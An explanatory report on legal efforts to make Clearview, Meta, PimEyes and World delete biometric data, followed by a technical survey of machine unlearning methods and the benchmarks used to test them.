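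In October 2023 the tribunal sided with Clearview on the second argument alone and overturned both notices. It accepted that the police were monitoring people's behaviour and that Clearview's work was related to this, since the tool could show where people were, whom they knew and what they did for a living. But it held that the GDPR did not cover the processing because the company did it for foreign governments.

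The ICO appealed, and in October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed the decision (*ICO v Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). The three judges held that the GDPR's exclusion covers activities over which EU member states kept control, and that it does not extend to a private company just because its work serves a foreign state. They also held that "behavioural monitoring" can include automatically collecting, sorting and storing data, with no human watching, if somebody may later use the data to build a profile of a person. On this reading, a company that fills a face database can be monitoring people before any customer runs a search. The judges sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the notices were justified, which it had not yet ruled on.

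Before that could happen, Clearview got permission to take the case to the Court of Appeal. Its lawyer had called the ICO's earlier appeal "meritless", and the company later called it "completely unprincipled", according to Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope*. The court was due to hear the case in the week of 19 October 2026, according to *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope* (Crane, 2026), an announcement from the barristers' chambers that supplied counsel to both sides.

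Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the three points in dispute at the three-day hearing, relying on the written argument of Privacy International, a charity that supports the ICO. Clearview contends that it does not itself monitor behaviour, that its processing is not related to its clients' monitoring, and that work for foreign states is exempt in any case. According to the charity, Clearview must win the first point and at least one of the other two, because it loses if the court finds that it monitors people itself. No judgment had been reported by early December 2026.

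If Clearview won, the ICO's case would end unless the Supreme Court took it up. If the ICO won, the dispute would return to the First-tier Tribunal for a hearing on the substance, with further appeals possible. The ICO has undertaken not to collect the fine until every appeal is over, and under British law a company normally need not comply with an enforcement notice while its own appeal is pending. So Clearview is not, for now, defying a binding order by failing to delete British faces. Meanwhile, it has kept collecting images, and the stated size of its database at least tripled between the notice and the Court of Appeal hearing.

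### Can Clearview tell which faces belong to one country?

Clearview has said that it cannot find the faces of one country's residents, which it would have to do to comply with an order to delete them. In 2021, it told the Canadian commissioners that their recommendations to stop collecting and to delete were unjustified and, in any case, impossible to follow.

The First-tier Tribunal largely accepted the technical point. The system has no function that determines where a person in a picture lives, and Clearview "cannot realistically perform that function" for the whole database. Websites usually strip location data from uploaded photos, and in the 2% of images that still have it, it shows only where the photographer stood. It would wrongly suggest that a Londoner photographed on a Spanish beach lives in Spain, or that a Japanese tourist photographed outside Buckingham Palace lives in the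 UK.

Yet 2% of 60 billion is 1.2 billion photographs. The tribunal found that Clearview could identify the British ones among them but had never done so, or even counted them. Clearview had done more for Illinois. After the 2022 settlement, it promised not to make embeddings from pictures on servers with Illinois IP addresses, or from websites with words such as "Chicago" in their URLs. But the tribunal also recorded that Clearview cannot detect where a website's server is. This is hard to reconcile with the Illinois promise, unless the company uses a different method there or has stopped checking.

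British Columbia's commissioner noticed the same contrast and asked why Clearview could not do for the province what it had offered to do for Illinois. Clearview said it could not, but gave no reason. It added that even the Illinois measures would not "ensure compliance" with what the commissioners wanted, according to Biometric Update's *Canadian court upholds Clearview biometric data ban*. Clearview is right about the limits of those measures, since a filter that depends on location data and web addresses will miss most of a province's faces. But that doesn't prove the company can do nothing, and the judge who first reviewed the order called its position a "bald assertion".

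Clearview also has information that it did not use in Illinois, as far as the tribunal's findings show. The database stores captions, page titles and the descriptions people write on their social media profiles, many of which mention a town or an employer. Software could sort those texts by likely country at modest cost. Once one photo of a woman is known to come from Leeds, the matching model could find her other photos, including those with no location.

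A simple calculation gives an idea of how far location data alone would go. Suppose that each photo has a 2% chance of carrying it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of a person's *n* photos does so is

$$P = 1 - 0.98^{\,n}$$

That is 18% for someone with ten photos in the database, 51% for someone with 35 and 87% for someone with a hundred. The real figures would probably be lower, because a site that strips location data strips it from every picture, so the surviving data are concentrated in particular sites and people. Captions and web addresses would raise the figures. Clearview could plausibly find a large minority of a country's residents this way, perhaps more, though nobody has published a test.

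Privacy advocates might not welcome such a search. To sort the database by country, Clearview would have to link each person's photographs and guess where that person lives, which is more profiling than it does today. It would also delete some people's photographs by mistake, but that is fairly harmless. If it deleted a Belgian's photographs while looking for Dutch faces, it would lose a few of its 60 billion pictures without harming the Belgian.

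Deletion also has to last, but a crawler that returns to the same web page will copy the same photo again unless the system recognises the face and discards it. To prevent this, Clearview would have to either keep an embedding of everyone it had removed, so that it could recognise them, or stop visiting the pages where they appear. The first option would mean keeping biometric data about the people it was supposed to remove.

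The Canadian order deals with these difficulties by requiring "best efforts" to stop collecting and to delete. Clearview objected that this wording was too vague to enforce, but the Court of Appeal for British Columbia upheld it in February 2026. Osler notes that such orders are a common response to breaches of privacy law. Under this wording, a company that cannot find every face must still remove those it can find. Compliance is hard to check, however, because the commissioner has no independent count of British Columbians in the database. If Clearview reported that its best efforts had removed two million images, he would have little basis for saying whether it should have removed twenty million.

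### Would a deletion order end the business?

Clearview argued in the Court of Appeal in London that an order to delete data could end its business, according to Burt (2026) in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. This is surprising on its face, because the company has no British customers and seems to have little need for images of British people.

The argument makes sense only if Clearview cannot tell which faces belong to UK residents. It could then be certain of deleting all of them only by deleting everyone's. The ICO's summary of its notice contains no "best efforts" qualification, so Clearview can at least argue that the order is absolute. Without the reference database, the company would have little to sell, because other firms also offer good matching models.

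The claim is much weaker if the faces can be separated, even roughly. The countries in the table, excluding Austria, which acted for a single complainant, have about 290 million inhabitants, less than 4% of the world's population. Their people are online more than most, so their share of the photographs is probably several times larger. If that share were 15%, Clearview would still keep about 50 billion images, including those of Americans, who are of most interest to its American customers. Its experience in Illinois also suggests that such a loss would not stop it, since the company kept growing after it blocked searches of some photographs from that state of more than twelve million people.

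The regulators can also reply that Clearview created the difficulty by choosing to collect faces without regard to where people lived, which left it with a database it could not sort. If being unable to sort the data were a defence, the most indiscriminate collector would be the safest from deletion orders. A court may still hesitate to make an order that would destroy a company over one country's share of its data, especially when police elsewhere rely on the service to identify victims of crime. The "best efforts" wording lets judges avoid that choice, and the First-tier Tribunal can substitute a different notice if the British case ever reaches the question of remedies.

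### Pressure on managers and owners

Because fines on Clearview had achieved so little, the Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers in October 2025. The GDPR allows member states to add criminal penalties to its fines, and Austria has made some deliberate misuse of personal data a crime. A manager facing such a case could risk arrest when travelling in Europe, which would affect them more directly than an uncollected fine against the company. The Dutch authority had announced in 2024 that it was looking into whether Clearview's directors could be held personally responsible.

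Such a complaint is only a request for prosecutors to investigate. They can drop the matter, and no indictment has become public. Even a conviction would not itself delete any data, because an Austrian criminal court has no more access to servers in Virginia than a data-protection authority has. Its effect would depend on whether Clearview's managers cared more about being able to travel to Europe than about keeping the European part of their database.

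American class-action lawyers instead tried to obtain part of the company. People who accused Clearview of misusing their photographs had sued in federal court in Chicago. Clearview could not afford the damages they sought, so the two sides agreed to an unusual settlement that would give members of the class a stake worth 23% of the company's value. They could turn the stake into cash if Clearview was sold or listed on a stock exchange.

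In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the settlement. According to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*, the judges objected that the deal covered people nationwide although no representative of the nationwide class had signalled agreement to it, and they called its benefits "meager". Bilyk (2026), in *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say*, reports the judges' harsher criticism that the deal served largely to preserve the lawyers' chance of a big payday later.

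The settlement had a further problem for people who want to be removed from the database. It would have made the victims part-owners of Clearview, so their compensation would have risen with the company's value. That value rests on the faces Clearview has collected, so deleting any photograph could have reduced their compensation. With the settlement gone, the claims are open again, and a new agreement could include limits on the data. But Clearview still has little money relative to the number of people whose faces it has collected, which is the problem that led to the first settlement.

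### The capability

The orders have not reduced what Clearview can do for customers who still have access. Its coverage has grown with its database. The British and Canadian orders, as the ICO and the judges describe them, cover images, embeddings and other personal data, but not the matching model.

The orders and withdrawals changed who can search for whom. Police in Leeds cannot use Clearview today, but an officer in Texas can still use it to look up a stranger from Leeds. Because every search runs against the whole database, the ICO considers that each one involves British faces, wherever the user is.

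How much this matters to someone in Britain depends on who Clearview's customers are. The First-tier Tribunal thought a British face was relatively unlikely to appear in the results, because foreign police mostly investigate crimes in their own countries, with exceptions for international criminals and cross-border threats. That assessment changes when the customer is a border agency, because much of its work involves foreigners. US Customs and Border Protection deals every day with travellers from the countries that ordered Clearview to delete their residents' data, and those travellers' pictures are probably still in the database.

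Full compliance with a general deletion order would severely impair ordinary searches, but Clearview would keep part of its product. Customers can already search a gallery of pictures they upload themselves, such as a list of wanted people, instead of the scraped images. The company also sells a separate version, Clearview Consent, for uses such as controlling who enters a building. Few customers used the galleries in 2022, which suggests that they pay for the billions of faces they could not have collected themselves.

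One feature does depend on continued collection. A customer can set an alert for a face and receive a message when Clearview's crawlers collect a new picture that matches it.

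## When have other companies given up biometric data, and what did they keep?

Some companies have been more willing than Clearview to delete biometric data. Meta, which owns Facebook, announced in 2021 that it would erase more than a billion face templates, and the identity project World has erased the iris data it collected in Kenya. Both kept the software that had produced the data. PimEyes, a face-search site open to anyone, has kept its database, although a German regulator considers the service illegal.

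### Meta

Facebook used to recognise its users in other people's photos, suggest their names as tags and tell them when somebody had posted their picture. To do this, it compared each face with stored templates, one for every user who had opted in. More than a third of its daily users had done so. In November 2021, *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition* (Pesenti, 2021) announced that the company would shut the system down and delete the templates.

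Meta had been under legal pressure for years. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection regulator, fined it $5 billion over its handling of personal information and restricted its use of face recognition, according to *Facebook Doesn't See Your Face*. In 2020 Meta agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit under the Illinois biometric privacy act, and a court gave final approval in February 2021. Pesenti nonetheless presented the deletion as the company's own choice, citing "growing societal concerns" and the lack of clear rules. He did not describe any outside check on the deletion.

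JURIST's *Facebook shuts down facial recognition program following $650M settlement* (2021) reported that the company kept DeepFace, its recognition model. The announcement did not cover users' photos either, and Pesenti said Facebook would still encourage people to tag their friends by hand. Meta therefore deleted the face scans, the part of its system that the Illinois act most clearly covers, and kept the photographs, which the act exempts.

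It could rebuild the templates from what it kept. At the 15.4 milliseconds per face that Deng and colleagues measured for their own network, one photo each of a billion people would take

1,000,000,000 × 0.0154 seconds ≈ 178 days

on one machine, or a little over four hours on a thousand. The tags would supply the names. The real obstacle was legal, since Meta would have needed fresh consent from many of those people.

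The deletion stopped Facebook's automatic photo descriptions for blind users from naming people, which they had done in about 4% of photos. But Pesenti wrote that Meta would keep working on face recognition, and he singled out systems that run on a person's own device as a promising approach.

Meta has since worked on something similar. In February 2026, MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that Meta wanted its glasses to identify people the wearer looks at, and had discussed releasing the feature since early 2025. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, asked the FTC and state enforcers to block the feature before its release (EPIC (2026)). WIRED then found the main components in a Meta app downloaded more than 50 million times, according to Digital Trends. The code turns faces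 into biometric signatures and compares them with a database on the user's phone. Ubergizmo (2026) reported that the code was still inactive in June, and that Meta maintained it had deployed no such consumer feature, had made no final decision and would not create a central database.

With such a design, a regulator would have no single reference database to order deleted, because each phone would hold a small one. The company could argue that the phone's owner possesses that database. An Illinois case against Apple suggests that courts may resist this argument. On 30 September 2026, a judge held that face data in Apple's cloud count as the company's even when encrypted (Rijo, 2026, *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*). That ruling concerned cloud copies, so a company whose face data never leave the phone could still make the argument.

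### PimEyes

PimEyes offers the public roughly the same service that Clearview offers the police, and charges for further details of a match. The data-protection authority of the German state of Baden-Württemberg reported that the site advertised 900 million faces in 2020, up from 100 million in 2018 (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, 2020). The collection has since grown to billions of images, according to noyb's *No action taken against PimEyes*.

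PimEyes's founders, Łukasz Kowalczyk and Denis Tatina, sold the site in 2020 amid controversy over its policies. Biometric Update reported that the terms of service then referred to the owner only as "the Operator" and gave a contact address in Belize. Kowalczyk and Tatina later launched another face-search engine, Public Mirror, so even shutting down PimEyes would not have removed their knowledge of how to build one.

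Two German authorities have pursued PimEyes. LfDI Baden-Württemberg opened proceedings in May 2021, when its head, Stefan Brink, warned in its *Gesichtserkennung* (2021) that people stood to lose their anonymity. By December 2022 it had begun proceedings for a fine, according to Coulthard (2022). PimEyes answered that it processes no personal data, because it analyses only public photographs and cannot tell who is in them. No fine has become public.

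In July 2020 a person complained to Hamburg's data protection authority after failing to get PimEyes to give them access to their data or delete them. In August 2022 the authority told noyb, which represented the complainant, that it could not enforce a decision, according to PPC Land. PimEyes had claimed at different times to be based in Poland, the Seychelles and Belize. In October 2023 noyb sent the authority information from the Polish company register about an address PimEyes had used (noyb's case log). After more than five years the authority concluded that the service was unlawful and that PimEyes should have answered the request. It sent the company an "information letter" but did nothing more, because PimEyes now seemed to be in Dubai and did not reply. On 30 April 2026 noyb announced that the complainant was suing the authority (MLex, *Noyb sues Hamburg data watchdog over lack of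 action against PimEyes*, 2026). PimEyes was still running at the time.

In the Hamburg case, PimEyes could easily have complied. Clearview can argue that it doesn't know which faces are British, but PimEyes had to find only one person's pictures, which is the service it sells. It could have run the complainant's photo through its own search and deleted the results. Its crawlers might have collected the same pictures again later, but the company never tried to delete them.

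### World

World, formerly Worldcoin, aims to give each person one digital identity, a World ID, which they can use to prove to online services that they are not a bot. To register, people look into a device called the Orb, which photographs their irises and converts the pattern into an iris code, a string of zeros and ones. World compares the new code with every stored code by counting the digits that differ. If very few differ, the same person has registered before. Otherwise the newcomer receives a World ID and some cryptocurrency, and World keeps the code to compare with those of later applicants.

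The stored codes thus serve the same purpose as Clearview's reference database, and deleting them undermines it. Someone whose code World had erased could register again, collect a second payment, and return to a service that had blocked them. World initially gave this as its reason for refusing to delete iris codes, according to the decision of Bavaria's data-protection authority (BayLDA 2025). The authority handles the European case because World's European subsidiary is in Munich.

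In December 2023 BayLDA told World that storing the codes as plain text did not protect them adequately. In April 2024 World gave users a way to have their codes deleted, but withdrew it in May, when it introduced a new storage system. The new system splits each code into two "shares", which look like random numbers on their own. Tools for Humanity GmbH, a German company, holds one share, and World's Munich subsidiary holds the other.

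The two companies can check a newcomer without putting the shares together. In a simple scheme of this kind, each digit x_i of a stored code equals a_i + b_i, where a_i is random and the sum wraps round at some large number. If y is the newcomer's code, the count of differing digits is

$$d = \sum_i y_i + \sum_i (1-2y_i)\,a_i + \sum_i (1-2y_i)\,b_i$$

The company holding the a's can compute the middle term on its own, and the company holding the b's can do the same for the last term. Adding the three terms, with the same wrapping, gives the distance to the old code, although neither company still stores that code whole. Both companies do receive each newcomer's code in plain text during registration, before the system splits it.

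World concluded that it had erased the iris codes and that the shares were not personal data, so nobody had a right to have the shares deleted. It added that its contracts forbade merging them. BayLDA rejected this. Both companies act on the instructions of the Worldcoin Foundation, which runs the project from the Cayman Islands and could change those instructions or waive the contractual penalty for merging. They also keep their shares with the same cloud provider, Amazon. More fundamentally, the Foundation can recognise a returning person without merging the shares. BayLDA said that "only the number of calculations has increased" since the Foundation used the codes to do this.

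BayLDA's reasoning seems right on this point. Splitting the codes makes a stolen database much less useful to a thief who gets only one half. It doesn't help someone who wants their data erased, and for a few months it left them worse off, because the old system had just begun to offer deletion.

#### Bavaria and Spain

In December 2024 BayLDA ordered the Foundation to erase both the codes and the shares it had collected through its European operation since July 2023, to obtain explicit consent for keeping such data in future, and to let users have their data deleted. Failing to comply with all the orders would cost €440,000 in penalty payments, far less than Clearview's fines, though BayLDA reserved the right to impose fines as well. The deadlines begin only when the decision becomes final. World told BayLDA that it would appeal, according to BayLDA's *First results of the “Worldcoin” investigation*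 (2024), and no court ruling has been reported since. The company may therefore keep the European shares for now.

World could comply fully with the erasure orders and still keep some users' photographs, because the orders name only codes and shares. The Orb normally deletes its photographs, but users could agree to let World keep them so that they would not need a new scan if the method of computing codes changed. World could compute new codes from those photographs, though using the codes would put the company back under the same consent rules. Users who had not agreed would have to return to an Orb to get a new code.

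In March 2024, Spain's data-protection authority ordered World to stop collecting and processing data there, and the National Court supported the measure, according to IAPP's *Spain's National Court backs AEPD's Worldcoin decision* (2024). When the temporary order ran out, World made a legally binding promise to stay out of Spain until Bavaria had reached a final decision (AEPD's *Worldcoin commits to stop its activity in Spain* (2024)). Deletion was left to the Bavarian order, which covered all data collected in Spain, according to Escudé Macià's *Iris-scanning crypto project Worldcoin ordered to delete all collected data* (2024). World stopped scanning Spaniards within months, but the deletion of their data still depends on the appeal.

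#### Kenya

Kenya is the only place where a regulator has confirmed that World deleted its data. In June 2022 the data-protection commissioner told World to restrict its processing, and World replied that it would continue, according to the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025). The commissioner ordered it to stop collecting data in May 2023. That August a court barred further collection and required World to preserve what it had gathered since April, according to IAPP's *Kenya orders Worldcoin to cease iris scans, preserve collected data* (2023). The court's order temporarily prevented World from deleting that data.

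On 5 May 2025, Kenya's High Court ruled for several civil-society groups that had challenged the project. It found that World had collected the data without registering, without properly assessing the risks and without valid consent, partly because it paid people in cryptocurrency. The judge rejected World's objection that it had not been served abroad, because it had agents in Kenya and had defended the case through a Kenyan law firm without complaint. Kenyans.co.ke's *High Court Declares Worldcoin’s Activities Illegal, Orders Biometric Data Deletion* reported that she ordered World to delete the data within seven days under the commissioner's supervision.

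On 20 January 2026, more than eight months after the judgment, the commissioner announced that World had complied (Capital Business, *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans’ Worldcoin biometric data*, 2026). The notice covers "all biometric data previously collected from Kenyan citizens", as quoted in *Why Worldcoin has deleted data collected from Kenyans* (Kagonye, 2026). If that includes the shares, World must have found the Kenyan ones in both halves of its database. It could plausibly have done so because each registration happened at an Orb in a known place. If so, split storage would not be a technical barrier to deletion in Europe.

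### Does a local stake explain who obeys?

| Case | Stake in the place | Could the firm separate the data? | Deleted | Kept, or possible to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, United States | Headquarters, staff, assets, users | Yes, each template belonged to an account | More than a billion templates, as announced | DeepFace, photos and tags; templates could be recomputed |
| PimEyes, Germany | No confirmed office; site open to German users | One person, easily; a whole country, doubtful | Nothing known | Everything |
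| World, Kenya | Agents and lawyers; scanning suspended in 2023 | Apparently | All biometric data, according to the regulator | Scanning method; new codes need new scans |
| World, EU | Two German companies, staff, users | Probably, by place of registration | Plain-text codes, by World's account | Shares, from which the codes can be restored |

None of these deletions extended to the software that recognises a face or an iris, unlike the FTC's order against the photo app Everalbum.

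An obvious explanation for the pattern is that companies obey where they have something to lose. PimEyes and Clearview both fit this explanation well. Vlačihová notes that Clearview still has not appointed the EU representative that the GDPR requires.

World fits this pattern less well. Its largest known stake is in Germany, where it has an engineering company and a subsidiary that helps run the system, but it has kept the shares and continued to dispute the order there. In Kenya it defied the commissioner in 2022, while its agents were working there, and deleted the data only after it had stopped scanning and lost in court. A local stake seems to make a company answer letters and hire lawyers, but whether it deletes anything may depend more on whether it has run out of appeals. World also hopes to operate in almost every country, so it still had a future market to protect in Kenya after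 it stopped scanning, and defying a court there could have hurt it elsewhere.

The burden of deletion matters too. Meta deleted templates that it could recompute within days, for a feature its business didn't need. World lost its Kenyan registrations, but its system kept working for everybody else. Burden alone can't explain why PimEyes ignored a request that would have taken minutes, unless the company feared that answering one German would amount to accepting German law and invite thousands of similar requests.

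Three companies are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, especially since Meta was not acting under a deletion order. The comparison between Kenya and Europe is the most useful because the company and the kind of data are the same, but the two differ in World's local stake and in how far the court cases have progressed. The cases do support the narrower claim that a regulator has little hope of getting data deleted unless there is someone it can take action against, and that this alone is not enough.

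The pending disputes could improve on this. If World loses its appeal and erases the European shares, that would suggest the final ruling mattered more than what World has to lose, which hasn't changed. The Hamburg lawsuit raises the question of whether a regulator can give a company something to lose when the company has avoided that position. noyb argues that the authority could freeze PimEyes' funds in Europe, order its service providers to delete the data, or act against its Georgian managing director.

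## Can the effect of banned data be taken out of a trained model?

Meta deleted more than a billion face templates but kept DeepFace, its recognition model. A regulator who objects to how a company collected its training data may also want the data's effect on such a model removed. Machine unlearning aims to do this without retraining the model from scratch. So far, the only dependable way is to retrain all or part of the model without the data. Methods that need less computation mostly suppress the knowledge in the model's output, and further training often brings it back. Even perfect unlearning would leave many capabilities in place, because the model can also learn them from the remaining data.

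### The standard: a model that never saw the data

Call the full training set D and the part to forget F. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, complain that researchers apply the word "unlearning" to too many different things. They would reserve it for one guarantee, which compares the altered model with one trained from scratch on D∖F, meaning D without F:

$$\mathrm{Unlearn}(\mathrm{Train}(D),\,F)\;\sim\;\mathrm{Train}(D\setminus F)$$

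The sign ∼ means the two sides have the same probability distribution. Training involves chance, such as in the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data end with different weights, and there is no single correct model to match. Exact unlearning makes the two distributions identical, while approximate unlearning lets them differ by up to some tolerance, on a measure the researcher has to state.

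A company can't meet this standard by finding and deleting the right weights, because each training example changes a great many weights slightly, and every later change builds on the earlier ones. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues note in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) that nobody has an efficient way to measure how much one example contributed to the finished model. Limiting each example's contribution in advance, as a privacy technique called differential privacy does, isn't enough either. The contribution stays above zero, and if it were zero for every example, the model could learn nothing.

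### Which capabilities would survive perfect unlearning

Under this standard, an ideally unlearned model keeps the capabilities that training on D∖F alone would have produced and loses those that depended on F.

Unlearning banned photos would leave a model's ability to match faces mostly intact. Suppose a court ordered Clearview to unlearn every British face in its training set, and these made up 2% of the 70 million images. The correct result would be a model trained on only the other 68.6 million. It would probably match faces, including British ones, about as well as before, because Deng and colleagues needed far fewer photos to train an accurate network. The loss would be greater if the unlearned photos included most of the training photos of some distinctive group, such as small children.

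Something similar happens with image generators. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of CommonCanvas, a model trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Some of those were people's own photographs with Mickey Mouse in them, and the model can draw a recognisable Mickey although its training set contained no unlicensed Disney pictures. A film studio that had its own images removed from a training set could likewise find that the model still draws its characters.

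Yoon and colleagues describe a contrasting case, in which a developer copies worked mathematical solutions from a rival's model without permission and trains its own model on them, and the model gets better at mathematics. If it would not have improved without them, true unlearning has to make it worse at mathematics in general, including on problems outside the copied set. If the model only refuses to answer the copied problems, it keeps the benefit. Yoon and colleagues admit that this implication is often uncomfortable, because the data someone wants removed may also support abilities that everybody wants to keep.

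If a company collected all of its training data unlawfully, F equals D and the standard requires an untrained model, so unlearning amounts to destroying the model.

Unlearning banned data will usually remove some of what a language model learned from it and leave the rest. A private person's address that appeared only on one banned website should disappear, while the model's grammar and general knowledge stay. But the model could still infer some personal details. Bogen and colleagues imagine a user who tells a retrained model a few public facts about a man whose records the developer has removed. The model has learned from the records of similar people, so it may still guess his state of health correctly.

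Dangerous knowledge is harder still to tie to particular documents. A developer can remove a file describing the smallpox virus, but Bogen and colleagues point out that high-school chemistry is enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules. Removing all that chemistry would ruin the model for students. A user can also paste the missing information into a prompt, and the model can then reason about it as if nobody had removed it.

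### Retraining one part at a time

Retraining from scratch meets the standard by definition but is very expensive for a large model. Bourtoule and colleagues tried to reduce the cost by planning for deletion before training. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the training data at random into separate parts, called shards.
2. Train one model on each shard, with no exchange between them.
3. When someone uses the system, let the models vote on the answer.
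4. When someone asks for a deletion, retrain only the model whose shard held that record.

With 20 shards, deleting one record means retraining on a twentieth of the data. The developer can reduce the retraining a little further by feeding each shard to its model in slices and saving a copy of the weights before each new slice. Retraining then starts from the last copy saved before the deleted record appeared. For a single deletion, slicing speeds up retraining by at most 1.5 times on average.

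The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. With S shards, a random record misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/S. If the company deletes K random records in one batch, the share of the data on which it has to retrain is, on average, about

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^{K}$$

For 20 shards this gives:

| Records deleted together | Shards to retrain, on average | Share of the training data |
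|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 40% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99% |

An order like those against Clearview concerns everyone in a country. Even if their images made up only 1% of a training set of 70 million, the order would affect 700,000 records, and every shard would contain some of them. The company would have to retrain everything, as it would without shards. According to Bourtoule and colleagues, the method offers no advantage beyond about three requests per shard. They designed it for individuals who ask to be forgotten, and they cite data from Google suggesting that such requests affect around one record in a million.

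More shards would reduce the retraining needed but make the model less accurate, because each part learns from less data. Even on simple tasks, accuracy fell by more than five percentage points with more than 20 shards. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the researchers handled 39 deletion requests only 1.36 times as fast as by full retraining, and the share of images whose correct label was among the system's five best guesses fell by 19 percentage points.

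They recovered most of the lost accuracy on another image task by starting every shard's model from one they had already trained on public data. With ten shards, they lost less than one point on the same measure. This works for deletion only if the starting model was not trained on the data to be deleted, and a developer who began with a model trained on web-scraped data could not promise that.

A company that expected a deletion order from one country could keep that country's data in separate shards, then obey the order by dropping those shards' models from the vote, without retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues tested a milder version, with three imaginary countries whose residents asked for deletion at different rates. Grouping the records by their likelihood of deletion reduced retraining but lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.4%. To separate data by country, the company has to know where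 people live when it trains the model, and Clearview says it cannot tell.

Sharding would also be awkward for face search. The company would have to store one embedding per model for each face, so using 20 models would increase the rough figure of 123 terabytes to about 2.5 petabytes. Each time the company retrained a model, it would have to run all the photographs through that model again.

Above all, developers cannot apply sharding to a model they have already trained. Bogen and colleagues give Meta's Llama 3 405B as an example of a large model that was not trained this way and cannot be converted afterwards. In their survey *Unlearning in LLMs*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) consider the approach rarely practical for modern language models because it needs a special training process and much more storage.

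### Replaying the original training

A newer exact method keeps one model and records how it was trained. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, logged the order of the examples, the random seeds and the size of each adjustment, and saved copies of the model during training. To delete some examples, the system goes back to the last copy saved before any of them were used, then repeats the rest of the training with blanks in their places.

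The largest test used Pythia 2.8B, a language model. After the researcher deleted a random 5% of the examples, all 2,775,208,960 of the model's weights were identical to those from a separate run that had blanks in place of the same examples. The test covered only extra training that the researcher gave an existing model, not the model's original training. The exact match also depends on leaving blanks, and a developer who closed up the gaps instead would get slightly different weights.

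Replay has the same problem as shards when the deleted records are scattered. If K records lie at random places in a training run that uses each record once, the first one appears on average 1/(K + 1) of the way through. For 60 records that is 1.6%, so the system has to repeat about 98% of the run. Abdullah X accordingly does not claim that deletion takes little compute. Replay also requires the original log and a clean saved copy, which rules it out for most models now in use.

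### Three ways to approximate it

Developers of existing models therefore adjust the finished weights. Most methods for doing this use a "forget set" of texts that represent the unwanted knowledge and a "retain set" of texts on which the model's behavior should not change.

#### Gradient ascent

A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the actual continuation more probable. Gradient ascent does the reverse on the forget set. If π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the true continuation y of a text x, the method adjusts the weights to minimise the average of

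$$\log \pi(y\mid x)$$

This quantity has no lowest value. As the probability approaches zero, its logarithm goes towards minus infinity, so the method keeps lowering it long after the model has stopped giving the unwanted answer. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls the result "catastrophic collapse". In their tests, the model's general ability soon dropped to zero and it produced gibberish. Developers usually add a second term that rewards the model for doing well on the retain set, which delays the damage.

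#### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues changed the formula so that the pushing dies away. They compare the model's current probability for the unwanted answer with the probability that the original model gave it. If r is the ratio of the two, their method minimises the average of

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)$$

where β is a positive constant that the developer chooses. A little calculus shows that each example now pushes on the weights with a strength of 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where gradient ascent always has a strength of 1. With β = 1, the strength begins at 1, because r is 1 at the start. When the unwanted answer has become ten times less probable, the strength is 0.18, and at a hundred times less probable it is 0.02. The method thus mostly leaves an example alone once the model has stopped producing it.

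In a test called TOFU, a model first learns the biographies of 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. Earlier methods struggled to forget even 10% of the data without wrecking the model. Zhang and colleagues got reasonable results when forgetting half of it or more.

#### Representation misdirection

The third method interferes with the model's intermediate calculations instead of its answers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, developed it to take knowledge about weapons and hacking out of language models. As a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, that later layers use. Write h(x) for the activations that one chosen layer produces for a text x, and h₀(x) for what the same layer produced before any change. The method adjusts the weights to minimise

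$$\underbrace{\lVert h(x_{\text{forget}})-c\,u\rVert^{2}}_{\text{scramble}}+\alpha\,\underbrace{\lVert h(x_{\text{retain}})-h_0(x_{\text{retain}})\rVert^{2}}_{\text{preserve}}$$

averaged over both sets of texts. Here u is a random direction that stays fixed throughout, c sets how far the activations move in that direction, and α sets how much weight the retain set gets. On a dangerous topic, the later layers receive something close to noise and the model answers badly. On other topics the activations stay nearly the same, so the answers do too.

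### Has the knowledge gone, or is it hidden?

A model that no longer gives an answer may have lost the knowledge, or may still hold it in its weights, which is called suppression. Researchers disagree about which of the three methods only suppress knowledge. In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) sort methods by their developers' intent, so they count gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation as attempts at removal, and representation misdirection as suppression. Yoon and colleagues don't class any of the three as unlearning, because none guarantees a match with a retrained model. Ren and colleagues acknowledge recent findings that many methods meant for removal behave like suppression in practice.

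The common tests often can't distinguish the two. Yoon and colleagues checked whether each of the leading tests compares the altered model with a retrained one.

| Test | What the model should forget | Comparison with a retrained model | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Biographies of invented authors | Yes, as first designed | Answers resemble those of a model that never saw the biographies |
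| MUSE | Memorised passages and knowledge | Only for its privacy check | Little trace of membership in the training set; otherwise, low recall |
| RWKU | Knowledge about the real world | No | The model withholds the knowledge under many kinds of question |
| WMDP | Hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking | No | The model does worse on such questions |

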